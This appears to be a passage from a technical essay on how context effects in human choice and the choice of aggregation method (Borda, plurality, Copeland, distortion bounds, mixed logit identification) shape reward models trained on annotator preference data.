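With fixed tastes, that change could happen only if the $469.99 camera drew its buyers mainly from people who had preferred the cheapest one. Those people would have to like the best camera most, the worst next and the middle one least. That would be odd, since buyers of the best camera would more naturally come from those who had already paid extra for quality. The result also held when students looked through five cameras before choosing, so they were not just learning what was on the market.

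Simonson and Tversky explain the preference for middle options by proposing that people give disadvantages more weight than advantages of the same size. A middle option has only small disadvantages compared with its neighbours, while an extreme option has a large one. However, students seemed to avoid the lowest quality much more than the highest price. They split 51% to 49% between a cheap Emerson cassette player and an expensive Sony. When a mid-priced Sony was also offered, only 9% chose the Emerson, but 43% still chose the expensive Sony.

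If annotators behave similarly, they could choose a medium-length response more often when it appears with both a shorter and a longer one. This shift would also make annotators with different tastes look more alike than they are.

### Comparisons with earlier questions

Even when people see only two options at a time, options they saw earlier can still influence their choice, because they remember them. Simonson and Tversky offered students gifts made up of cash and coupons for books or CDs, and told them that one student would receive the gift he or she chose. Half of the students first made three choices in which an extra coupon cost $15 in cash, while for the other half it cost $5. Everyone then chose from pairs in which an extra coupon cost $10.

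Of the students who had seen coupons for $5, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen them for $15. Both groups chose from identical final pairs. A similar experiment with computers produced a larger difference, but those students could reasonably have been learning what memory ought to cost. That explanation is less convincing for the gifts, since the value of $10 and a book coupon does not depend on earlier offers.

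Annotators often judge many prompts in a row. If the same thing happens to them, they could judge the same pair differently after several very long responses than after several short ones. A reward model that processes each pair separately could not correct for this.

### Does the attraction effect survive outside simple displays?

Most early demonstrations used imaginary products described by two numbers, which may have made the decoy unusually easy to spot. Some researchers suspected that students relied on the decoy because the numbers meant little to them. Simonson reports that when Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart explained the numbers more fully in 1987, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

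Simonson and Tversky responded with tests that used physical products. Students examined samples of paper towels and facial tissues, then chose between a good towel, a good tissue and a poor version of one of them. The good towel's share was 63% when the poor option was a towel and 52% when it was a tissue. In another test, students could keep $6 or trade it for an elegant Cross pen, and one in ten received what they chose. The pen's share rose from 36% to 46% when an unattractive pen was also on offer, and only 2% took the unattractive one. The rise was significant only at the 10% level, so it could be due to chance. Payne, Bettman and Simonson found a larger effect with bets that people actually played.

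The dispute returned in 2014, when Frederick and colleagues argued that the effect may be confined to stylised displays that represent every feature with a number. They usually did not find it when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Yang and Lynn also reported failures to replicate it. Huber and colleagues replied that the effect is reproducible when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) review this literature in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* and side with Huber and colleagues. Wikipedia's *Decoy effect* lists conditions of this kind: people should care about both features roughly equally, and the decoy should be easy to recognise as inferior but not too unattractive.

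That defence limits how much the effect matters in practice, because the effect may be reliable in a suitable experiment but rare in ordinary shops, where few products are plainly worse than exactly one competitor. However, the effect does not strictly require numbers, since the towels and tissues had none. Valkanova and Yordanov also describe a 1999 study by Slaughter and colleagues, who found the effect when people judged job candidates on video. Other researchers have reported it for policy options and for choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later.

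Chatbot responses are harder to compare than beers because they differ in many ways and take time to read. Huber and colleagues expected complexity to weaken the effect because people would find it harder to notice that one option is worse than another. But responses sampled from the same chatbot may include two versions of one answer, one with an obvious mistake. Annotators would easily see which version was better, and that could make them more likely to prefer it to a quite different answer.

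### The Moral Machine

A third option can also let people refuse to choose between the other two. This was the issue in a dispute over the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*. In each scenario, a car's brakes had failed and people or animals would die whatever it did. Visitors had to choose between two outcomes, such as the car continuing ahead and killing an elderly man or swerving and killing a child.

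The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. By varying who was in danger, they estimated how much each characteristic affected the chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also tended to spare women over men and people of high social status over those of low status. One natural interpretation is that the public wanted cars to treat people unequally.

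Bigman and Gray (2020) challenged that reading in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, arguing that visitors had no direct way to ask for equal treatment. When they added an option for the car to decide without considering a person's age, gender or status, most people chose it. Awad and colleagues published a reply alongside the criticism.

Adding a third option can change which policy people appear to support without violating independence of irrelevant alternatives. In an invented example, 100 people are asked whether a car should spare a child or an elderly man. Eighty of them want the car to ignore age, but if forced to choose, 60 of them would spare the child and 20 the man. The other 20 want age to count, and split 15 to 5 in favour of the child. A question with two options therefore gives 75 votes for the child and 25 for the man. Adding the option to ignore age changes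 the result to 15 for the child, 5 for the man and 80 for ignoring age. The odds between the child and the man are 3 to 1 both times, but the first result suggests that the car should favour the child, and the second that it should ignore age.

So both results could be accurate. The forced choice shows which way people lean when they must favour someone, but it can't distinguish a person who wants age to count from one who thinks it shouldn't and reluctantly picked the child. A regulator deciding whether cars should consider age at all would get a more direct answer from the three-option version.

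One reason to force the choice is that some people may pick "treat them equally" because it sounds fair and lets them avoid an unpleasant decision. Another is that a car has to do something, and one of the two people will die. However, a car could follow a rule such as staying in lane or choosing at random, and people may sincerely prefer that. If everyone who wanted equality had chosen at random in the original experiment, their answers would have cancelled out. They could not have created a preference for the young, but they would have made it look weaker than it was among the other respondents.

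Annotators face a milder version of the same problem when they must pick one of two unacceptable chatbot responses. If they could reject both, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, developers would learn that neither response was acceptable.

### Choice models with context terms

A statistical model can represent these effects if it lets an option's score depend on the other options shown. Simonson scored each option based on its features and the importance that students attached to them, then added 1.17 if another option in the set was inferior to it. This addition multiplies the option's weight in Luce's rule by about 3.2. For students who expected to justify their choices, the addition was 1.61, which multiplies the weight by 5. In a separate analysis, being the middle option added 0.63, nearly doubling the weight.

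Simonson had designed the options himself, so he knew which were inferior and which were in the middle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, describe a neural network that learns such effects from choices. It builds on a general way of breaking up an option's score. If $u_A(S)$ is the score of option A in choice set $S$, then

$$u_A(S) = v_A + \sum_{k} v_A(k) + \sum_{k,l} v_A(k,l) + \dots$$

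Here $v_A$ is A's basic score, $v_A(k)$ is the change in that score when option $k$ is present, and $v_A(k,l)$ is the further change when $k$ and $l$ are both present. The sums run over the other options in the set. The model then turns the scores into probabilities as Luce's rule does. If all the terms after $v_A$ are zero, the model is Luce's rule.

The attraction effect means that $v_A(k)$ is positive when $k$ is an inferior version of A. The similarity effect means that $v_A(k)$ is negative when $k$ resembles A. The compromise effect means that $v_A(k,l)$ is positive when A lies between $k$ and $l$.

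In the earlier example of two letters to a landlord, the short letter A has a weight of 4 and the longer letter B has a weight of 3, so 57% of annotators choose A in a pairwise comparison. If we add a copy of B that cites the wrong clause of the lease and has a weight of 1, Luce's rule predicts 50% for A, 37.5% for B and 12.5% for the faulty copy. But if adding the copy also raises B's score by 0.5, B's weight rises to about 4.9. B then beats A, with 40% choosing A and 10% choosing the copy, while B's share rises from 43% in the pair to 50%. No mixture of fixed tastes could produce that increase in B's share.

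The number of terms grows very quickly. With 20 options there are already 380 terms of the form $v_A(k)$, and many more for larger combinations. DeepHalo works from the options' features, so it doesn't have to learn each term separately. Each layer averages information about all the options in the choice set, then uses that average to adjust the representation of each option. In the basic design, one layer captures the influence of single competitors, two layers add the influence of pairs, and so on. Researchers can therefore limit the complexity of the effects by limiting the number of layers.

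The network gives the same answer whatever order the options appear in. This is sensible if order doesn't matter, but the model cannot represent a habit of choosing the first response unless position is one of the features.

We also can't tell from a context term alone what caused it. The general formula can reproduce any set of choice probabilities, including those of the red and blue buses. If we fitted it to the whole town's choices, the red bus could get a negative term when the blue one is present, even though no commuter had changed her ranking of car and bus. To claim that individuals changed their minds, we would still need repeated choices from the same people or a violation of regularity.

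A developer also cannot estimate these terms from pairwise comparisons alone. In a comparison of A and B, the data show only the difference between $v_A + v_A(B)$ and $v_B + v_B(A)$. A large gap could mean that A is much better, or that A happens to look good next to B. To separate the two, the developer needs choice sets of different sizes and some assumption about which terms are zero.

### Testing the effect on chatbot responses

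The experiments on people described above used products, bets, gifts and job candidates. Bansal and colleagues came closer to chatbot data when they had people rate two responses while seeing both, but they did not add a third.

Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters and found an attraction effect in both, even when the prompt warned against it. This matters for datasets like UltraFeedback, where a language model does the scoring, but it does not fill the gap in evidence about human annotators. Even models built to imitate particular people do so poorly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real responses. Among other distortions, the simulated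 people were too rational, which would be a serious fault in a study of context effects.

Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment. They would randomly assign human annotators to see either responses A and B, or A, B and a slightly worse version of B, and check whether B's share rises. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 59%, which is about the average rise Huber and colleagues found between groups, they would need around 480 independent choices in each group. If the rise were only 3 points, as it was when the same students chose twice, they would need more than 4,000 in each group.

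## Can the format alone reverse a group's ranking?

The earlier example of 100 annotators showed that a group's ranking can reverse between formats even if everyone answers from a fixed ranking. Such a reversal could affect a trained chatbot. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem. Response A is blunt criticism, B is warm encouragement, and C mixes the two. Of the annotators, 45% rank them A, C, B, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, B, A.

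| Response | Preferred in pairs | Average share of pairwise wins | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | By 45% over B, 45% over C | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | By 55% over A, 30% over C | 0.425 | 0.30 |
| C | By 55% over A, 70% over B | 0.625 | 0.25 |

C comes first if the developer asks about each pair equally often and fits one score per response, but last if the developer asks for the best of three. Collecting more data in either format would only make the developer more confident in the result that format gives.

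The two formats would train the chatbot to give different responses. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs gives scores of 0.34 for C, −0.14 for A and −0.20 for B. Fitting Luce's rule to the best-of-three choices gives weights of 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C. If the original model gave the three responses equally often and the penalty β is 0.1, as before, the formula for the ideal trained model can be applied to both sets of results. A chatbot trained on the pairs would give C about 99% of the time, and one trained on the best-of-three choices would give A about 98% of the time.

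Converting the best-of-three choices into pairs would not fix this. Each choice of A becomes "A beats B" and "A beats C", so the converted data contain 45 wins for A over B for every 30 wins for B over A. This implies that 60% of people prefer A to B, when only 45% do. The 25% who like C best also prefer B to A, but a best-of-three question records only their first choice.

### Why balanced comparisons rank by Borda score

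The average share of pairwise wins in the table is the Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to balanced comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores, even when the annotators disagree and no single set of scores could describe them all. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score.

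If the fitted model predicted that C would win 60% of its comparisons when it actually wins 62.5%, raising C's score would improve the fit. At the best fit, therefore, each response's predicted average share of wins equals its real one. With $n$ responses, this means that for every response $i$

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \text{Borda score of } i$$

A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its average predicted chance is higher too. The scores and the Borda scores must therefore rank the responses in the same order.

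The fitted scores only have to match the average win rates, so their predictions for individual pairs can be wrong. In the poem example, they predict that A beats B 52% of the time and beats C 38% of the time. These average to the correct 45%, but the predicted winner between A and B is wrong.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to the mathematician Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed what it implies when the data omit something that affects people's answers, such as the annotator's identity.

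A Borda ranking can place another response above the majority's favourite. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, C, B and the other 45% rank them C, B, A. A beats each of the others by 55 to 45, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head-to-head. But C beats B unanimously, so its Borda score (its average win rate against the other two) is 0.725, compared with 0.55 for A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to rank a Condorcet winner first among the known weaknesses of Borda scoring.

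### Why best-of-k choices resemble a plurality vote

In a plurality vote, each person names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins. A best-of-three question about the same three responses is a plurality vote. When the developer fits Luce's rule, training again stops when predictions match the data, but here the data are the shares of people who chose each response, so second and third places don't affect the scores.

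The match with plurality is looser when each choice set is a small sample from many possible responses. Suppose annotators choose the best of four responses drawn at random from ten. An annotator's second favourite wins in 67% of the sets it appears in, because it loses only when her favourite is also present. Her fifth favourite wins in only 12%. In pairwise comparisons, the same two responses would win 89% and 56% of the time. The result depends more on people's top choices as the choice set grows, and when the set contains all ten responses, only favourites count.

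Full rankings of the three poem responses are enough to compute either the Borda score or the plurality vote, so the group's order depends on how the developer uses the rankings. Splitting them into pairs gives the order C, A, B. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the same rankings gives C, B, A, with weights of about 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24.

### What happens when developers train on majority labels

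Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a Bradley-Terry model fit to these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many other options each one beats by majority vote. The reason is the same as for the Borda score, except that each option's share of wins against another is either 0 or 1.

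For the poem, C wins two majorities, B wins one and A wins none. Together with the earlier results, this means the same people can produce three different rankings.

| Data | Voting rule | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Every pairwise answer | Borda | C, A, B |
| Best-of-three choices | Plurality | A, B, C |
| Majority label for each pair | Copeland | C, B, A |

The Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, so in the 55–45 example it would choose A, the majority's favourite. But it ignores the size of each majority, so a 55 to 45 win counts as much as a 70 to 30 win or a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers deliberately convert their data to majority labels because they regard the disagreement as noise. This conversion can remove a minority's view, as can the filtering of HelpSteer3-Preference.

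Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation for why RLHF works well despite the weaknesses of Borda scoring. Developers usually collect only one label per pair, so the recorded share of wins for each pair is already 0 or 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that training on such data ranks a Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one.

This guarantee applies to the labels collected, which may not reflect the population. Suppose the developer asks a different random annotator about each of the three pairs of poem responses. C wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.70, or about 39%. A wins both of its comparisons 20% of the time and B 17%, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. So the guarantee would often hold for the wrong response. A reward model that pools many similar prompts, each with one label, might also produce a ranking closer to Borda, since pooling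 recovers the original shares.

### How much is a second choice worth?

Whether A or C is the better response depends on how much people value their second choice. Suppose each person's favourite is worth 1, her second choice is worth $v$, and her last choice is worth 0, with $v$ between 0 and 1. A is the favourite of 45% and nobody's second choice, so its average value is 0.45. C is the favourite of 25% and the second choice of everyone else, so its average value is $0.25 + 0.75v$.

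C is therefore better on average if a second choice is worth more than about 27% of a favourite. Borda scoring implicitly sets this value, $v$, to 0.5 and plurality sets it to 0, but neither question format measures it. The pairwise data lead to the better answer if people who want blunt criticism would find the mixed response nearly as useful as their favourite, and the best-of-three data do if they would find it useless.

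Siththaranjan and colleagues state the Borda side of this more generally. A response's Borda score is its average percentile in people's own rankings, so the gap between first and second place counts the same whether a person cares a great deal or barely at all. They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If 80% of users feel this way, the response that omits the grants wins 80% of comparisons. But if including the information would make each of these users 1 point worse off and each of the others 20 points better off, it would raise the average by 3.2 points.

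Ignoring strength of feeling can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Giving more weight to stronger preferences would also give annotators a reason to exaggerate.

Critics also complain that Borda scoring favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups of readers. One group strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score.

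If people answer as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, medium summaries in this example win only 50.3% of their comparisons, a margin so small that chance could easily decide the order in a real dataset. If people answered without noise, medium summaries would win two-thirds of their comparisons, and the problem would be much easier to see.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same pattern in surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers used the responses to estimate how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each answer. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the third answer had the highest Borda score, even though each group ranked it second or third. A modest change in how often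 each answer appeared in comparisons would have changed the Borda winner. The responses came from real people, but the researchers simulated the comparisons and selected this question as an illustration. People were also describing their own plans, so it is hard to justify treating the answers as options that a group could choose between.

First choices show that a response has supporters who put it above everything else on offer, which a high Borda score does not show. But when several responses appeal to the same people, those people's votes are split among them. In the poem example, the 55% of annotators who rank A last divide their votes between B and C, so A wins with 45%. Near-copies of a response can also split its votes, although they can distort Borda scores too.

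A first choice also doesn't prove a strong preference, because the 45% who choose A might like C almost as much. Annotators can also benefit from answering dishonestly in both formats. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda scoring gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the best-of-three vote, C's supporters could defeat A, their least favourite, by pretending to like B best, which would give B 55% of the vote.

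### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward

A developer could try to avoid choosing a voting rule by estimating how much each response is worth to people on average. Shirali and colleagues argue that this average is the natural target for a single chatbot serving everyone. A person's choices depend only on the gaps between her rewards, so adding a constant to all of her rewards should not change the group's ranking. They show that this kind of requirement rules out alternatives such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group, and leaves only weighted sums of people's rewards, which give the average when everyone is weighted equally. They accept, though, that how to combine people's interests is a social question as well as a technical one.

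No method can reliably rank responses by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many comparisons it has. This has been proved for any population with at least two types of people, as long as the chance of choosing a response changes smoothly with its reward.

Two invented populations show why. In the first, 25% of people prefer A to B by 4 points and 75% prefer B to A by 0.67 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those who prefer A choose it 98% of the time and the others choose it 34% of the time, so the comparisons split 50–50 overall. A's average reward is still 0.5 points higher than B's, because the people who prefer A have much stronger preferences.

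In a second population with A and B swapped, 25% strongly prefer B and 75% slightly prefer A. The comparisons still split 50–50, but B now has the higher average reward. A method that uses only the pooled answers receives identical data from both populations, so any ranking it gives will be wrong for at least one of them.

The problem comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. As a person's preference for a response grows stronger, her chance of choosing it rises more and more slowly, because it can't go above 100%. A preference of 4 points is six times as strong as one of 0.67, but it moves the choice probability only three times as far from 50%. If probability rose in a straight line with reward, the pooled shares would give the average.

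First choices would reveal the average reward of each option under one assumption about how people vote. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe a model by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each person's rewards add up to 1 and she votes for each option with probability equal to its reward. Someone who values A at 0.7 and B at 0.3 votes for A 70% of the time. An option's share of the votes is then an unbiased estimate of its average reward. But people don't vote this way if they always choose their favourite or if they follow Luce's rule, in which the probability of voting for an option grows exponentially with its reward.

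Knowing which pairs of answers came from the same annotator lets Shirali and colleagues estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct the training for it. The proof also does not imply that ordinary training will go badly wrong. In a simulation, they relabelled the HH-RLHF dataset as if equal numbers of annotators preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on anonymous labels still agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training it only on labels that all three types agreed on raised agreement to 93.9%.

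### How much can a group lose?

Distortion measures how far a method can fall short of the highest possible average reward, which economists call welfare, because it sees only which responses people prefer:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest achievable welfare}}{\text{welfare the method achieves}}$$

A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best outcome, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case it achieves half of what was possible.

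If people answer without noise, first choices do better on this measure than Borda scores. Suppose there are four responses and each person's rewards add up to 1. A third of people rank the responses A, C, B, D, another third B, C, D, A, and the last third D, C, A, B. C beats every other response by two to one, so it wins under both Borda and Copeland. But if each person values only their favourite, C is worth nothing to anyone, while A, B and D each have an average reward of 1/3, so the distortion is infinite under both rules.

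Plurality can't fail this badly. With four responses, the winner is the favourite of at least a quarter of people. Each of these people gives it at least a quarter of their total reward, so its average reward is at least 1/16. With $m$ responses the minimum is $1/m^2$, and Gölz and colleagues report that no rule that always picks a single winner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They think this result shows that a model without noise is too pessimistic, and they don't take it as a good argument for plurality, which most voting theorists dislike.

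Their own model assumes that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with scores equal to her rewards multiplied by a number $s$. This number measures how reliably people pick the response they value more, and it is the same for everyone. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the penalty β in training.) The main bounds depend on the quantity

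$$D = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

If people choose their least valued response over their most valued one 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34. All the bounds below are proven and assume unlimited data.

| Method | Distortion | With $s = 4.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person and many responses | At least $D$ | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | Exactly $D$ | 2.34 |
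| Borda, or RLHF with no penalty for drifting | At most $D^2$, and at least about $s$ when $s$ is large | At most 5.5 |
| RLHF that must stay close to the original model | Can grow exponentially with $s$ | No fixed limit given |

Nash learning trains the chatbot to produce a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other mix. With $s = 4.6$, Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the highest possible welfare, while Borda guarantees only 18%. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning applies only to the population as a whole, so a subgroup could do much worse.

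An example shows why no method can beat $D$. Suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's average reward is 0.19, and each other response's is about 0.08. But with $s = 4.6$, every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, so A can't be identified from the data. A method choosing among many responses will therefore probably pick a different one and get less than half of the available welfare.

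$D$ grows as people become more reliable. When people sometimes choose the response they value less, how often they do so shows how strongly they prefer the other. Someone who always picks the better response makes the same choices whether she prefers it slightly or strongly.

The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the chatbot tends to give. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response C that the original model almost never produces. The penalty for drifting from that model prevents training from making C common, which leaves A and B. Their scores come mainly from how often each one beats C. A tiny minority that loves B can give B slightly more wins over C, so RLHF favours B even if A is worth far more to people on average. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no limit for some ways of choosing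 which responses to pair.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that RLHF does not inevitably have this result. They analyse a version that limits how extreme the scores can be. If the responses in the preference data come from the same distribution as the original model's answers, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to $s$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. If the distributions differ, the distortion in a typical case also grows with the logarithm of the largest mismatch. A response that is 100 times more common in the data than in the model's output would therefore cause only about twice as much distortion as one that is 10 times more common.

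## Can pairwise comparisons reveal that people disagree?

Pairwise comparisons can sometimes show that annotators' tastes differ, but they may not show how. Suppose 70% of annotators like playful answers and 30% dislike them just as strongly. If each person makes one comparison, the data look exactly like those from a population in which 40% like playful answers and 60% don't care. Asking annotators to pick the best of three answers can distinguish these two populations, as long as people choose as the statistical model assumes.

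### How opposite tastes cancel

The example uses a model that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics. The model describes each response by a list of known features, such as relevance or style. A person's taste for a feature is the number of points that one unit of it adds to a response's score. Each person follows Luce's rule with her own tastes, so the share of the population that chooses response A from a choice set $S$ is the average of everyone's probabilities:

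$$P(A \text{ from } S) = \int \frac{e^{t \cdot x_A}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{t \cdot x_j}}\, f(t)\, dt$$

Here $x_A$ lists A's features, $t$ lists one person's tastes, $t \cdot x_A$ is her score for A, and $f$ is the distribution of tastes in the population. Economists call this the random coefficients logit model, or mixed logit. The recovered preference is now the whole distribution $f$. The data identify $f$ if no other distribution would produce the same shares.

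Suppose three responses differ only in tone. A is playful (+1), B is neutral (0) and C is formal (−1). In one population, half the people have a taste of +2 for playfulness and half have −2. In another, everyone has a taste of 0.

| Question | Half +2, half −2 | Everyone 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| B or C | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| A or C | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Best of A, B and C | 44%, 12%, 44% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

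When people compare two responses at a time, the divided population's answers cancel, because 88% of the people who like playfulness choose A over B but only 12% of those who dislike it do. When people choose among all three responses, those who like playfulness choose A 87% of the time and those who dislike it choose C 87% of the time. Both groups choose B only 12% of the time, so their answers no longer cancel.

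### What pairwise data reveal and what they hide

The cancellation comes from the symmetry of the logistic curve, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives the Bradley-Terry probability for a score gap of $z$. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, a person with taste $t$ pushes the share above one half by exactly as much as a person with taste $-t$ pushes it below.

If $f(t)$ is the share of people with taste $t$, and one response is more playful than another by $d$, the share who prefer the more playful response is

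$$P(d) = \frac{1}{2} + \sum_{t>0} \big[f(t) - f(-t)\big]\left(\sigma(td) - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The data depend only on $f(t) - f(-t)$, the surplus of people with each taste over people with its opposite. If 70% have a taste of +2 and 30% have −2, the surplus at +2 is 40%. It is also 40% if 40% have a taste of +2 and the rest have 0. Both populations prefer A to B 65% of the time and A to C 69% of the time. But when choosing the best of three, the first population picks A, B and C about 61%, 12% and 27% of the time, and the second about 55%, 25% and 21%. The difference matters to a developer because a playful chatbot would annoy 30% of the first population and nobody in the second.

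We can also express the limit in terms of moments, which are averages of powers of people's tastes. If $m_k$ is the average of $t^k$, then for small differences in tone

$$P(d) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m_1}{4}d - \frac{m_3}{48}d^3 + \frac{m_5}{480}d^5 - \dots$$

Only odd moments of the distribution of tastes appear in the formula. The first moment, $m_1$, is the average taste, so pairwise data reveal it. But the variance of tastes is $m_2 - m_1^2$, and the formula does not depend on $m_2$, so pairwise data cannot show how widely people's tastes vary.

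Pairwise comparisons can still suggest that tastes vary. If everyone had the same taste, $m_3$ would equal $m_1^3$. In the 70–30 population, a single taste that fits the 65% for A against B would predict 78% for A against C, but the actual figure is 69%. A developer who trusts the model could conclude that annotators don't all share one taste, but couldn't tell whether the others dislike playfulness or don't care about it. This sign disappears when the opposing groups are the same size.

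Pairwise data can reveal the average taste if scores depend on known features that the developer can vary by small amounts. Without that assumption, Shirali and colleagues proved, anonymous comparisons cannot reliably rank responses by average reward. In the earlier example of a 50–50 split, a quarter of people strongly preferred A and the rest slightly preferred B. If the developer could write versions of A and B that were only a tenth as far apart, A's version would win 51.2% of comparisons, which correctly shows that A has the higher average. This works because the logistic curve is almost straight when scores are close. However, detecting such a small lead with 80% probability would take about 13,000 comparisons, and real responses rarely differ only by a small amount of one feature.

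### How a third option helps

Suppose the three responses have tones of $x$, 0 and $-x$. A person with taste $t$ chooses the neutral one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{tx} + e^{-tx}}$$

Replacing $t$ with $-t$ leaves this unchanged, so it is an even function. People with opposite tastes both lower the neutral response's share, whereas in pairs they cancel. For small $x$, its share is

$$\frac{1}{3} - \frac{m_2}{9}x^2 + \frac{m_4}{36}x^4 - \dots$$

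This supplies the even moments that pairwise data hide, while A's lead over C supplies the odd ones.

In *The random coefficients logit model is identified* (2012), Fox, Kim and colleagues proved the general result for economists studying consumer choice. Chidambaram and colleagues applied it to chatbot training in an AISTATS 2026 paper. Even one choice per person is enough to identify the distribution of tastes if the number of people is unlimited and the conditions below hold.

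| Condition | How it could fail with chatbot data |
|---|---|
| Each choice set has at least three responses | The developer collects only pairs |
| Scores are a weighted sum of known features, and each person follows Luce's rule | People care about something that isn't on the list, or the other responses affect their choices |
| Features take every value in some region around zero | Some features are all-or-nothing, such as whether a response refuses the request |
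| People's tastes are independent of the responses they see | People write their own prompts, and those who ask for poems have different tastes from those who ask for code |
| Extreme tastes are rare enough for the moments to determine the distribution (the Carleman condition) | This is unlikely to fail, since normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy it |

The features need to vary only within a small region, which makes the theorem easier to apply than earlier results that required very large differences between options. They do have to vary, though, so asking everyone about the same three responses is not enough. Other distributions of tastes could also produce shares of 44%, 12% and 44%. For example, 38% of people could have a taste of +3, 38% a taste of −3 and 24% a taste of 0.

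To distinguish this population from the one split between +2 and −2, the developer has to change the responses. If the tones were twice as far apart, the neutral response's share would be 2% in the population with tastes of ±2 and 8% in this one, because the people who don't care would still choose it a third of the time. If the tones were half as far apart, the shares would be 24% and 21%. The theorem assumes that the developer knows such shares exactly for every combination of features in the region.

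A quantity can be identified and still be hard to estimate from a finite dataset. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that the cumulative distribution and quantiles of tastes in this model are only irregularly identified. Normally, four times as much data halves the error in an estimate, but with irregular identification the error shrinks more slowly. This affects numbers a developer would want, such as the share of annotators who dislike playfulness, which is a value of the cumulative distribution. A developer can avoid the problem by assuming a few fixed types of annotator, but the answer then depends on that assumption.

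### When pairwise comparisons are enough

Three options are not always necessary, although the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues has "the necessity of ternary preferences" in its title. Chidambaram and colleagues note themselves that a developer can do without the third option if she has many varied comparisons from each annotator and can work out that annotator's tastes directly. The number of comparisons this requires grows with the number of features.

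Pairwise comparisons can also reveal disagreement if the developer knows that everyone's taste for one feature has the same sign. Suppose everyone has a taste of +1 for accuracy, while half have +2 for playfulness and half have −2. One response has one more unit of accuracy and one more unit of playfulness than another. People who like playfulness score the first response 3 points higher and choose it 95% of the time. Those who dislike playfulness score it 1 point lower and choose it 27% of the time. Overall, people choose it 61% of the time. If nobody cared about playfulness, they would choose it 73% of the time, so pairwise data can distinguish the two populations.

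The two groups no longer cancel because they are not exact opposites. The opposite of someone who likes accuracy and playfulness is someone who dislikes both, and the developer has ruled that person out. Since $f(-t)$ is zero for every taste $t$ that occurs, $f(t) - f(-t)$ equals $f(t)$, and the pairwise data determine the whole distribution if extreme tastes are rare enough. Economists can often make this kind of assumption about price, because almost nobody prefers to pay more.

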